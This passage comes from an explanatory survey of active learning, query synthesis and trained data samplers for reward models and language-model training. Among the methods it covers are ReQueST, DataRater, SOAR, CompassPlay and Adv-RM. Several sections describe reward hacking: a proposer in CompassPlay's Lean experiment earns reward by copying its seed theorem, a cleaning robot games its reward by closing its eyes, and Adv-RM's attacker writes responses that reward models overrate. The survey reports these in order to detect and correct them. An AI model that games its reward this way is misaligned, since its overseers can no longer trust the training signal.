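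Generated photographs were hard to label. Zhu and Bento considered separating cats from dogs, since cat-like dogs might make good training examples, but their labellers could not confidently identify most of the generated animals. They switched to cars and horses and told the labellers to skip any image they could not recognise. Even with a newer generator, Mayer and Timofte found that the car and horse images the classifier was uncertain about were very hard to label, and GAAL did clearly worse than random selection on these two classes.

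Better generators help, but they don't remove the cause. A generator is a continuous function, so a small change in z makes a small change in the image. On any path from a z that gives a cat to a z that gives a dog, the classifier's output must cross zero at some point, and the image there may be neither animal. Random values of z may seldom land in these transitions, so the generator can look excellent on random samples, but GAAL's search leads to them because it looks for images where the classifier's output is near zero.

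### Returning to real data

Mayer and Timofte's method, ASAL, still generates an uncertain image, but requests a label for the most similar real image in the pool instead. Raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity, since shifting a digit slightly changes many of them. ASAL therefore also compares images using features from a network trained to compress and rebuild images, or from the GAN's discriminator.

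On MNIST 5s and 7s, ASAL reached 98.5% accuracy with 200 labels, while random selection needed 500 to do the same. ASAL beat random selection on eight of ten benchmarks. One weak result was in spotting eyeglasses in photographs of faces, where it did only marginally better than random. Few people in the pool wore glasses, so the sampler could generate a face with glasses that the classifier was uncertain about, then retrieve a very similar face without them. Matching by the classifier's features fixed this, but those features change with each retraining, so the sampler has to recompute them for the whole pool.

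The generator in ASAL mainly saves time. Scoring every image in the pool usually gives results at least as good, and Mayer and Timofte treat that as the upper limit for their method. But with a pool of 16 million images, scoring them all took about 53 minutes a round, while ASAL took 44 seconds. Training the generator took about 25 hours, so with the other preparation, ASAL saves time overall only after roughly 30 rounds. The company has 300,000 pairs and eight rounds, so it would do better to score every pair.

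Ru, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sentence Learning by Adversarial Uncertainty Sampling in Discrete Space*, do something similar with text. A sentence can't change by a tiny amount, but the vector that a language model uses to represent it can. Their method, AUSDS, takes the vector x of a labelled sentence and moves it towards the classifier's dividing line. The simplest version takes one step in the direction that increases the classifier's loss:

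x′ = x + step size × gradient of the loss at x

The new vector generally matches no sentence. AUSDS finds the unlabelled sentences whose vectors lie nearest to it, adds some random ones so that the search does not stay in one neighbourhood, and requests labels for the most uncertain ones.

The gains in accuracy were small and depended on how the method moved the vector. One task was to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. With labels for 4% of the data, the best version reached 51.9%, compared with 50.0% for random selection and 49.5% for ordinary uncertainty sampling. With labels for 10%, a different version reached 47.4%, four points below random selection. AUSDS consistently chose sentences 10 to 52 times as fast as a scan of the whole pool.

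Both methods guarantee real queries, but they also restrict them to what the pool contains. Suppose the sampler generates a question about medication doses that would expose an error in the reward model, but the logs contain no questions about doses. The nearest real prompt might be about a pharmacy's opening hours, and its label will not correct the error.

Adversarial training can also choose from a pool without generating any queries. Sinha, Ebrahimi and Darrell (2019), in *Variational Adversarial Active Learning*, train an encoder that compresses each image into a short code z, and a discriminator D that estimates, from the code, the probability that the image is already in the labelled set. The two networks minimise different losses:

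discriminator: −(average log D(z), labelled images) − (average log(1 − D(z)), unlabelled images)

encoder: −(average log D(z), labelled images) − (average log D(z), unlabelled images)

The encoder's loss is low when the discriminator classifies every image as labelled. Another loss term requires the code to contain enough information to rebuild the image, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same code. The sampler then requests labels for the images that the discriminator rates least likely to be labelled, on the assumption that they contain something the labelled set lacks.

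This method, VAAL, chooses images without using the classifier's predictions. This helps in the first rounds, when a poorly trained classifier's uncertainty estimates are unreliable. But VAAL may request labels for a new kind of image that the classifier already handles well, and skip familiar-looking images that it gets wrong. Sinha and colleagues report higher accuracy than random selection and several earlier methods, and later replications have re-examined that result. Choosing real images also doesn't guarantee answerable queries, since active learning failed on real visual questions in Karamcheti and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section.

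### A penalty for improbability

A less rigid approach allows queries to depart from the data but subtracts something from their score when they do. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use this approach to train reward models for agents that move through an environment. Their method is called ReQueST, for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A query is a trajectory τ, meaning a sequence of states and actions, and the sampler looks for the trajectory that maximises

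J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is an acquisition function, p is the probability that a model of the environment gives to the trajectory, and λ sets the weight on realism. In the digit experiment described below, λ is 0.1 when J measures disagreement among four models. A query that is a thousand times less probable than another therefore scores 0.1 × log 1,000, or about 0.7, lower on realism. Disagreement among four models can be at most log 4, about 1.4, so a very informative query can still score higher overall.

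To obtain p, Reddy and colleagues let an agent act at random, record what happens and train a model on the record:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ given s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ given s₁, a₁) × ...

Here s₀ is the starting state, a₀ is the first action and s₁ is the next state. The formula doesn't include the probability of the actions, so the penalty discourages impossible events but lets the sampler explore bad decisions. For example, a trajectory in which a car swerves off the road at full speed isn't penalized for the driver's decision, as long as the car moves realistically.

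The reward model sorts each step of a trajectory into good, neutral or unsafe, each with a fixed reward. In every round, the sampler generates one trajectory for each of up to four acquisition functions, a user labels every step, and an ensemble of reward models retrains on all the labels so far. The table lists the functions and the queries each produced in a car-racing game.

| What J rewards | What the label is for | Typical query in the racing game |
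|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in the ensemble | Settling what the reward models are unsure of | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Catching behaviour that the reward models overrate | The car drives along the road and takes a bend |
| Low predicted reward | Adding examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
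| Distance from labelled trajectories | Covering new behaviour before the other scores are reliable | The car stands still |

The first function averages the KL divergence of each model's prediction from the ensemble's average prediction. This is another form of the BALD score from the previous section.

The second function looks for reward hacking before any agent is trained. In one experiment, an agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. The first demonstrations showed neutral states in the lower left and good states a little further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated that states even further in that direction were better, so the sampler's first queries with high predicted reward were in the upper right corner, well past the goal. The user labelled them neutral, and after a few more queries, those with high predicted reward clustered inside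 the goal.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three settings, using a program to simulate the user who labels the examples. On MNIST, the only real images available for queries were of the digits 5 to 9, and the test used the digits 0 to 4. In the navigation task, the agent started near the goal during training and near the trap in the test. The racing game used the same conditions for training and testing.

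ReQueST did better in all three tasks than methods that requested labels for behaviour from the training environment. In the navigation task, it recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap, whereas the agents trained by the other methods never succeeded. This gap is partly by design, because the other methods had almost no chance of reaching the trap, and so learning about it, during training. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation learners under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse.

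A fairer comparison gives both methods the model of the environment. Compared with random samples from that model, ReQueST needed fewer labels on MNIST and navigation and performed significantly better in the racing game. So part of its advantage comes from the acquisition functions, not just from the freedom to invent queries. In the racing game, removing the acquisition function for low predicted reward hurt performance most. On MNIST, queries chosen for novelty helped early on but later wasted labels because they kept showing the same few digits.

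### How much realism helped

Reddy and colleagues also varied λ, and the best value differed between the three settings. On MNIST, an intermediate value worked best. In navigation, they tried only the two extremes, and using no penalty worked better. In the racing game, strict feasibility (λ = ∞) worked best. Under strict feasibility, the sampler chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the model of the environment fills in each later state.

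The navigation task was designed to produce this result. Each query was a single step, and the agent can move at most a hundredth of the square's width in one step, so a strictly feasible query could never take it from the starting corner to the trap. With λ at zero, the sampler could make the agent jump across the whole square. Such a jump is physically impossible but easy to label, because the label depends only on where the agent lands. Every point in the square is a meaningful position, so no query can be garbled.

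In the racing game, a state is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and most combinations of pixels don't form a recognisable picture. Reddy and colleagues report that the optimised queries were incomprehensible even at high values of λ. A large enough gain in J can always outweigh a finite penalty, and the search may also find images to which the model of the environment wrongly assigns a high probability. To make the queries comprehensible, the researchers had to start each trajectory from a real state and restrict how later states could vary.

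These results are hard to apply to people because the users were simulated. On MNIST, the user was a program that compared each query with labelled images and returned a digit. It would return a digit even for a blur between a 5 and a 7, and always the same digit for the same blur, whereas Lang and Baum's volunteers were less consistent. The experiments therefore show how unrealistic a query can get before its label stops being useful to the learner, but not whether a person could still understand it. With human labellers, the best λ would probably be higher.

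*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later tested ReQueST with people, training an agent in a three-dimensional environment, and reports about a tenth as many instances of unsafe behaviour as is typical in reinforcement learning. The remaining instances can occur while collecting data for the model of the environment. If people supply that data while avoiding danger, or while doing tasks they would be doing anyway, the number of additional unsafe events can approach zero. The method needs no written definition of safety, but people must be able to recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states. Whether they can depends on the quality of the generated trajectories, and according to the study, some tasks will probably need more faithful models than it had. The study does not establish how the method would perform on a real robot.

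### When the label comes first

All these remedies assume that someone labels the generated example by looking at it. If the label is already known, the example can be unrealistic, as long as the learner can still learn from it.

In *Bayesian Generative Active Deep Learning*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2019) generate examples after labeling instead of before. They use BALD to choose a real image, a person labels it, and a generator then produces a slightly altered copy that keeps the label. They argue that the copy is about as informative as the original because a score's slope is zero at its peak, so a small step away hardly lowers the score. But this may not hold, because the best image in a finite pool need not lie at a peak. A copy similar enough to keep the label may also be too similar to add much. Still, on four image datasets, combining active learning with generated copies made learning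 more efficient than using either alone.

In *Generative Teaching Networks* (2019), Such, Rawal and colleagues train a generator that receives a label and produces an image to go with it. A new classifier trains on these pairs for a few steps and is then tested on real images. The researchers differentiate through all the classifier's training steps to calculate how changes to the generator would have altered the test result, and they adjust the generator accordingly. Many of the resulting images look nothing like real digits, yet a classifier trained on them quickly learns to recognize real digits.

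This shows that a learner can train on unrealistic examples and still work on real ones. An image labelled 7 can be useful even if no person would call it a 7, as long as it moves the classifier's parameters in the right direction. But the method doesn't solve the company's problem. It saves training time for later classifiers, but the test requires real images with correct labels, so the method needs human judgements up front, and the company is short of those.

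Tasks that a program can check are another exception, as the first section explained, provided that they are valid.

### What high probability can hide

When a person supplies the label, the query has to make sense to them, and its probability is only a rough guide to whether it will. Reddy and colleagues use the example of the trolley problem, in which a train will hit several people unless the driver diverts it towards one. If the ordinary data contains only cases where one track is empty or the train is already heading for the smaller group, someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who refuses to divert harm onto others will give the same answers. Their answers differ only in the rare case where the train is heading for the larger of two groups. That case is easy to understand, but a sampler restricted to probable situations would never generate it.

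Probable examples can also be uninformative. Tran and colleagues point out that generators trained only for likelihood tend to produce examples close to the most typical ones, which the classifier gets right more often as training goes on.

For a company that trains a chat assistant, the larger risk is that a response's probability reflects only the assistant's past behaviour. Suppose the reward model overrates a flattering, false answer that the current assistant gives to a particular prompt one time in a million. The sampler compares it with an ordinary answer that the assistant gives one time in a hundred. With λ at 0.1, the flattering answer's rarity lowers its score relative to the ordinary answer by 0.1 × log 10,000, or about 0.9. A human choice between two responses can supply at most log 2 of information, about 0.7, so disagreement between reward models could never offset this penalty.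 The flattering answer would stay out of the labelled data until policy training had made it common. For this reason, some adversarial samplers deliberately search for unusual responses.

Length also distorts the score. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it is nearly always lower for longer texts. If each token has a probability of about one third, an answer of 20 tokens has a log-probability of −22 and one of 200 tokens has −220. Even with λ at 0.01, the penalty is 2 points larger for the long answer, which is again more than any possible disagreement could offset. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects this but favours repetitive text, in which each token is easy to predict.

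ReQueST suggests a partial solution, because it penalises impossible consequences but leaves the choice of actions free. The company could likewise require its sampler to write fluent, relevant answers, even if the assistant would rarely give them. To set the penalty, it could have two people label a few dozen queries at each of several values of λ and see where they stop agreeing or start pressing "can't tell". Mixing in a few real pairs would show how often the same people disagree about ordinary conversations, so that the company doesn't mistake a difference of opinion for an unreadable query.

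## How can a model learn which examples help?

BALD, solve rates and ReQueST's four scores are all guesses, made in advance, about which examples will help a learner. A trained sampler instead learns from the learner's actual progress.

This puts one training problem inside another. The inner problem is the learner's usual one. The outer problem is to find parameters φ for the sampler that maximise

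average over sets X chosen by sampler φ of R(θ′(X))

Here θ′(X) denotes the learner's parameters after training on X, and R is the learner's performance on a separate set of examples. Researchers call this bilevel optimisation.

Each value of R requires a round of training. The company from the earlier sections buys labels in eight rounds, so its sampler would receive only eight rewards, far too few to train a neural network. The rewards would also be noisy. Accuracy on 100 held-out comparisons can change only in steps of one percentage point, and shuffling the training data could easily change it as much as a better batch would. A single reward for a batch of 100 pairs also doesn't show which pairs helped.

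When labels are scarce, a sampler can practise on a dataset that is already labelled. Researchers hide the labels and reveal each one only when the sampler requests it, so they can reuse the same dataset for thousands of practice runs.

### Predicting the gain from one label

Konyushkova, Sznitman and Fua (2017), in *Learning Active Learning from Data*, treat learning which examples help as a regression problem. They reveal a few labels, train a classifier and measure its loss on test data. Then they reveal one more label at random, retrain, and record how much the loss fell. They also record a description of the situation, including the classifier's predicted probability for the new point, the number of labels so far and the balance between the classes. After many repetitions, they train a second model to predict the fall in loss from the description. On a new task, the sampler requests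 a label for the point with the largest predicted fall.

Uncertainty sampling chooses points with a predicted probability near 0.5. In a toy example with two clouds of points, labelling such a point reduces the error most when the clouds are the same size, but a different probability is best when one cloud has twice as many points as the other. The regression can improve on uncertainty sampling by learning this shift, because class balance is one of its inputs.

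The labelled points are random in the practice runs, but in real use the method chooses them. A second version of the method corrects for this difference. It learns a rule for choosing a third point when two random ones have labels, uses that rule to pick the third point, then learns to choose a fourth, and so on.

Konyushkova and colleagues trained both versions only on artificial two-dimensional clouds of points, then tested them on finding mitochondria in images of rat brain tissue, tumours in brain scans and fraud in card payments. Both versions beat uncertainty sampling on all three tasks, and the second version did best. The method is greedy, since it values each label only by its immediate effect. It also requires retraining the model once for every record, which takes little compute for the small classifiers in these experiments but would take a great deal for a language model.

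### Treating each request as an action

A label can also help by improving later choices of which examples to label. Reinforcement learning can account for this if we treat each decision to request a label as an action.

*Active One-shot Learning* (Woodward and Finn, 2017) trains a single network as both learner and sampler. The network receives 30 images of handwritten characters from three classes, one at a time, and either names the class or requests the label. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and −0.05 for a request. The characters and the numbering of the classes change with every run, so the network can't memorise the answers. It has to store each label it receives and match later images to it.

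The rewards determine how cautious the network should be. If only the current image mattered, answering would be better than asking whenever the network's chance of being right, p, satisfied

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (reward for an error) > −0.05

The threshold is p = 0.475 when the reward for an error is −1, and 0.95 when it is −20. In tests on new characters, the network trained with −1 requested labels for 7.2% of images and got 81.8% of its answers right, while the network trained with −20 requested labels for 60.6% and got 92.8% right. An ordinary network that received every label got 91.0% right, but that figure covers every image, including the first of each class, whereas the networks that could request labels were able to avoid answering when unsure.

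*Learning how to Active Learn* (Fang, Li and Cohn, 2017) keeps the sampler and the learner separate. The learner marks the names of people, places and organisations in text. The sampler reads a stream of sentences and decides which ones to send for labelling, based on the words, the learner's predictions and its confidence. A single reward at the end of the run would give little guidance about individual decisions, so the sampler's reward for each decision is the change in the learner's held-out score. If the score goes from 0.50 to 0.53, 0.52 and 0.60, the rewards are 0.03, −0.01 and 0.08. They add up to the total improvement of 0.10, so apart from a discount on later rewards, the goal is still to maximise the total improvement.

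Training a policy on typical problems doesn't protect it against unusual ones. In *Learning to Actively Learn* (2020), Zhang and Jamieson train a policy for the worst case. They group problems by difficulty and judge a policy at each level by its highest probability of error on any problem up to that level. A policy trained for one level does best around that level, but their final policy does almost as well at every level as the policy trained for that level. Their search for worst-case problems also found some on which deterministic rival methods failed completely, because a problem can be chosen to exploit a fixed sequence of questions. On random problems, one of those methods did much better, but still worse than the trained policy.

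The idea also applies beyond choosing labels. In *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022), a teacher earns reward for the student's relative improvement and can take any action that affects learning, such as choosing the student's next task or setting the size of its next update.

### Differentiating through the learner's updates

A reward shows that the learner improved but not how each example contributed. When the learner trains by gradient descent, calculus can show each example's contribution. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) uses this to filter training text for language models, with the same basic technique as the Generative Teaching Networks in the previous section.

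Their sampler, a network with 50 million parameters, gives every text a score. A softmax turns the scores in a batch into weights w_i that add up to 1, and the learner takes a weighted step:

θ′ = θ − η × Σ w_i g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the learner's loss on text i, and η is the step size. If L is the loss on held-out text, the chain rule gives the effect of a little more weight on text i:

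∂L/∂w_i = −η × (g_i · ∇L(θ′))

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the inner product is positive, training on text i also lowers the held-out loss, so the sampler should raise that text's score. The actual method differentiates through two updates, which requires second derivatives and a lot of memory. Calian and colleagues tried up to eight updates and found that two worked about as well.

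They trained the sampler with eight learners of 400 million parameters each, then used it to discard the lowest-scoring texts. The best share to discard was 75% for the Pile, a large and messy collection; 50% for a lightly filtered web dataset; and 10% for C4, a cleaner version of that dataset. Filtering the Pile raised a billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, from 41.5% to 46.2%. Filtering C4 brought small gains and made a model of the same size slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

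Filtering reduced the computing needed to match a billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text by up to 46.6%. That figure accounts for the computing used to score the text but not to train the sampler, which took 58.4% as much computing as training one such model. Training the sampler therefore uses more computing than it saves if the sampler is used for only one model, but it can save computing overall if the sampler is used for two or more.

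Low-scoring texts included scanning errors, garbled encodings, long lists of numbers and private security keys, which are easy to recognise as poor training data. They also included non-English text, in a collection that is over 97% English. The sampler favours examples that lower the loss on the held-out data, so it can exclude a group from the training data if that group is rare in the held-out data. Calian and colleagues warn of this risk.

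### Learning which problems to practise

The company's assistant could also train on a large bank of mathematics problems with known answers. Each problem's usefulness changes as the policy improves, and training gives information only about the problems the policy has just attempted. Choosing which problems to train on is therefore a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who chooses between slot machines and sees only the payout of the one he plays.

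Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, train a sampler for this setting, which they call a curator. It is a language model with 600 million parameters that gives each problem a positive score. One step of training works as follows:

1. The system draws 2,048 candidate problems at random, and the curator picks 256 of them, with probabilities proportional to its scores.
2. The policy writes eight answers to each problem, a program marks them, and the policy updates.
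3. The system estimates how much the update improved the policy on each of the 256 problems.
4. The curator updates to make the problems with larger improvements more likely.

The third step does not require any new answers. If p(x) is the weight of problem x in the final evaluation, the estimate is

u(x) = p(x) × average over the old answers y of [π_new(y)/π_old(y)] × A(y)

π_old and π_new are the probabilities of the answer before and after the update, and A is the answer's reward minus the old policy's average reward. Suppose two of the eight answers are right. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If the update makes the right answers 12% more likely and the wrong ones 4% less likely, the average is (2 × 1.12 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.96 × 0.25)/8 = 0.03. This matches a rise in the solve rate from 25% to 28%.

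The system then divides u(x) by the probability that it would select the problem, which is an importance weight, and otherwise treats unselected problems as having an estimate of zero. If the curator simply kept a table of probabilities q(x), its update would be

new q(x) ∝ old q(x) × e^(step size × estimate)

For this version, Gu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the choices can fall behind the best available ones when usefulness changes slowly. The proof doesn't cover the real curator, which is a neural network so that it can score problems it has never tried. A cap on the size of each update keeps the curator's training stable.

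The table gives the highest test score, in percent, that each method reached within 100 steps of training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The middle column shows the better of two rival adaptive methods.

| Benchmark | Uniform selection | Better rival | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7 | 27.9 | 36.4 |
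| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 83.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| AIME24 (harder competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

The gain on AIME24 is two more problems out of 30, and uniform selection scored highest on MATH500. Taking each run's highest score also favours methods whose scores fluctuate. With a second model, Llama 3.2, the curator's lead over the better competing method on ARC-1D shrank from 8.5 points to 0.75, and a competing method scored higher on Zebra. The puzzle results are still encouraging, since the curator added only 9 to 19% to the training time.

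Gu and colleagues also replaced the improvement estimate with the average size of the advantages, which depends only on the solve rate when answers are graded right or wrong. Performance fell, so the estimate seems to contain useful information that the solve rate does not.

But u(x) measures improvement on problem x alone. The sum of these values equals the policy's total improvement only if practising one problem leaves the others unchanged, as in a table with a separate entry for each problem. In a neural network, practising one problem affects performance on many others, which is usually the purpose of training. u(x) could be as high for a problem whose answer the policy memorises as for one that teaches it a general method.

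### Rewarding a task writer for measured progress

A bank of problems may contain none of the right difficulty. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that fails all 128 attempts at each problem in a set. Training directly on those problems achieves little. The paper's method, SOAR, has a second copy of the model write easier problems to prepare the first copy for the hard ones.

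This proposer produces groups of 64 questions with answers. For each group, a copy of the solver trains on the questions for ten steps and then attempts a sample of 64 hard problems. Every question in group X receives the same reward:

R(X) = accuracy after training on X − accuracy before

The solver then returns to its earlier state before the next group. The proposer never sees the hard problems. Because the reward is just a number, reinforcement learning can use it without differentiating through the solver's training.

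To reduce noise, SOAR averages each group's reward over several training runs. When the average over three recent steps exceeds 0.01, the solver keeps what it learned from the best group, and later groups have to improve on that. The signal is faint, since this threshold amounts to less than one problem in 64.

Sundaram and colleagues report that training with the generated questions quadrupled the single-attempt success rate on hard problems from MATH, a competition benchmark, and doubled it on hard problems from HARP, another benchmark. Both rates started very low because the set contains only problems that the model had always failed. The questions helped even when most of the proposer's answers to them were wrong. A clear, well-structured question mattered more than a correct answer, so the model could write useful practice for problems it could not solve.

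The method takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) reimplements SOAR with four groups and four training runs per group, so each update to the proposer requires 16 short training runs. Yet these runs produce at most four different rewards for the 256 questions.

### From measured progress to gradients

CompassPlay estimates each task's effect without training a copy of the solver. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to the task, and let L_ref be its loss on reference problems that represent the target skill. If the solver took one small step of size η on the task, the reference loss would fall by

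U = L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg)

For a small step, the loss changes almost linearly, so

L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ L_ref(θ) − η × (g · g_ref)

where g_ref is the gradient of L_ref. Substituting this into the first equation gives

U ≈ η × (g · g_ref)

This is nearly the same quantity as in DataRater, except that CompassPlay takes the reference gradient before the step and uses the result as a reward.

The inner product also grows with the length of g. Suppose g_ref is (1, 0), task A's gradient is (2, 0) and task B's is (3, 6). B has the larger inner product, 3 against 2, although most of its step goes in a direction that does nothing for the reference problems. CompassPlay therefore divides by both lengths and rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

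reward = (g · g_ref) / (length of g × length of g_ref)

A now gets 1 and B about 0.45. Dividing by length departs from the derivation, in which a larger gradient lowers the reference loss more. The main reason to use the cosine is that it worked better in practice, though the comparison had only one run for each method. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine gave 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on mathematics, while the inner product gave 56.0% and 45.2%.

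The method is also approximate because its gradients come from imitating a correct solution, while the solver learns by reinforcement. *CompassPlay* also tested gradients from reinforcement learning, but using them for both the task and the reference increased compute from 93 to 161 GPU-hours (the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run) and gave lower accuracy.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model writes and solves tasks about short Python programs. The reference is a fixed set of 32 MATH problems with solutions, which the proposer never sees. The baseline rewards the proposer with the solver's failure rate on tasks the solver sometimes solves. Over three random seeds, CompassPlay averaged 58.4% on three coding benchmarks, 1.5 points above the baseline, and 50.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 points above the baseline.

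The mathematics result is less certain than the average suggests, because CompassPlay's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across seeds. Some of the gain may also come from the extra information in the 32 reference problems, since the baseline had no mathematics target. Computing the gradients makes each step about a third slower. After 69 GPU-hours, roughly the length of a full baseline run, CompassPlay led the baseline by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

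CompassPlay also did much better than the reimplemented version of SOAR, using 95 GPU-hours to SOAR's 109. The single SOAR run left the model worse than before training, and it departed from the original recipe in five ways. The run is good evidence that SOAR takes a lot of compute, but weak evidence about how well the original recipe works.

### The proposer that copied its reference

A second experiment used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check. The solver had to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. The proposer received a theorem the solver had already proved, called the seed, and wrote a new statement for the solver to practice on. The reference gradient came from the solver's own proof of the seed, because there was no separate set of reference solutions.

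This made copying the easiest way to earn a high reward. A statement identical to the seed can have the same proof, so its gradient points in almost the same direction and the cosine is close to 1. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible statements were near-copies, sharing more than 80% of their tokens with the seed. With the difficulty reward, the rate had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. In a check at iteration 39, 77.5% of the statements rewarded by cosine were the seed with only names and spacing changed. They passed the difficulty filter because the solver did not prove them on every attempt.

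The fix was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 − J)

J is the number of distinct tokens the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 1 and J = 0.9 gets 0.1, while a new statement with a cosine of 0.4 and J = 0.3 gets 0.28. The copying rate then stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150.

With this reward, the solver proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours (2,787 instead of 4,652). By iteration 150 the gap was small, at 2,031 theorems against 2,010, and *CompassPlay* reports only one run per method. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward, so the gradients contributed something.

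The coding experiment had no such fix, and its proposer's prompt contained no reference problems to copy. Hiding the reference is therefore a simple precaution where the training set-up allows it. A novelty factor based on shared tokens is a weaker precaution, because a proposer could learn to restate the same theorem in different terms.

### New data and new learners

A trained sampler is most valuable if it still works when the data or the learner changes. How well it transfers depends partly on its inputs. Konyushkova and colleagues could train their sampler on artificial clouds of points and then use it on brain scans because its inputs, such as a predicted probability or the number of labels so far, mean much the same in any task with two classes. Such a sampler can't learn that examples on one topic are more useful than examples on another, because its inputs don't include the examples'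 content.

A sampler that reads the content can learn such things, but it needs some way to relate new data to the data it was trained on. Fang and colleagues train their sampler on a language with plenty of labelled text, such as English, and then use it on another language. They represent words as vectors, with similar vectors for words that have similar meanings across languages. They report consistent improvements over standard active learning. Woodward and Finn's network also worked on characters it had not seen in training, but these came from the same collection as its training data.

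DataRater provides the broadest test of samplers on new learners. Calian and colleagues used samplers trained with 400-million-parameter learners to filter text for models with 50 million to a billion parameters, and results improved in 73 of 84 comparisons. However, all the models had the same basic design, and each dataset had its own sampler. A sampler trained with smaller, 150-million-parameter learners did less well.

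The examples that SOAR generates can themselves transfer. Sundaram and colleagues gave the most useful generated questions to a fresh copy of the original solver, which also made progress on hard problems from a benchmark that the proposer had never trained for. Actor-Curator and CompassPlay have less need to transfer because they keep adjusting to the current learner, but they have to repeat that adjustment in each new training run.

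Training a sampler on the company's 1,000 comparisons would leave too few to be useful. The company could instead train it on public preference data with the labels hidden, using small reward models to reduce the compute needed for retraining. Inputs such as the predicted probability, the disagreement between models and the distance to the nearest labelled pair would be the most likely to transfer to the company's data. None of these experiments used human preferences, so the company should first test the sampler against random selection on a public dataset not used in training.

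## How does an adversarial sampler find a learner's mistakes?

An adversarial sampler looks for mistakes the learner makes now, which avoids most of the repeated training needed to measure the learner's progress. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposes using one to protect a reward function from the agent that trains on it. The agent keeps searching for behaviour that scores well, while the reward function stays the same. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could close its eyes. The paper suggests making the reward function an agent too, which would look for situations that the system rates highly but a person rates low.

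The company's reward model has the same weakness while a policy trains against it. If a sampler finds the overrated responses first, people can label them, and the company can retrain the reward model before the policy exploits them. ReQueST does this for agents in simple environments, using queries with high predicted reward. Amodei and colleagues say the checking agent must be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. If the policy can find errors that the sampler can't, those errors stay in the reward model.

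### An attacker and two reward models

The 2016 paper covers this idea in a single paragraph. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues developed a version of it called Adv-RM in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). They thought paying people to judge every response would be too expensive and difficult, so they used a second reward model instead.

R₁ is the reward model under attack, and R₂ gives a second opinion. Adv-RM rescales both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A language model, the attacker, then writes responses and learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

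R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above the threshold T

R₁ − C, otherwise

T is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting model's responses to the same prompt. C is a constant large enough that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The table shows what four responses would earn when T is 0.

| Scores from the two models | R₁ | R₂ | Reward if λ = 1 | Reward if λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
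| Both good | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.45 |
| Good and bad | 1.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| Excellent and good | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Both bad | −0.3 | −3.0 | −0.3 − C | −0.3 − C |

The attacker should look for responses like the second, which R₁ may be overrating. With λ at 1, the third response earns more, even though both models rate it highly and differ only in how highly. Raising λ to 1.5 puts the second response ahead. The threshold rules out the fourth response, a bad answer that neither model would reward. Without the threshold, it would earn the most, at 4.2.

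Bukharin and colleagues tested these choices in a synthetic setting, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Under a strict standard, an attack succeeded if R₁ scored the response above average but the larger model put it among the worst few percent. The full method succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 16% when the two reward models had equal weights and 0% without the threshold.

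They tried values of λ from 8 to 12. At λ = 10, the first two responses in the table would earn −9.8 and 16, so R₁'s score hardly matters once it is above the threshold. The attacker then looks for the responses that R₂ rates lowest among those R₁ rates above average.

Adv-RM collects the responses that the attacker writes during its training. It keeps a response if R₁ scores it above the threshold and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If R₁ − λR₂ follows a bell curve for ordinary responses, about one in 40 of them would pass the second test. Adv-RM then pairs each remaining response with an ordinary one that R₁ scores above average for the same prompt, and labels the ordinary one as better. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch on the combined data. The next round attacks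 this new model.

The old reward model ranks these pairs in the opposite order to their recorded labels, and such pairs produce the largest gradients on its scores in Bradley-Terry training. If a recorded label is wrong, the gradient is just as large but moves the scores in the wrong direction.

### What the attacks found

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the leading reward models of the time and reported a success rate of over 80%. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred its response to an ordinary one, but a judge considered it worse. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as judged by people and by two language models. The last column gives the success rate, as judged by people, of a simpler attack that trains a policy against the reward model for three times as long as it should.

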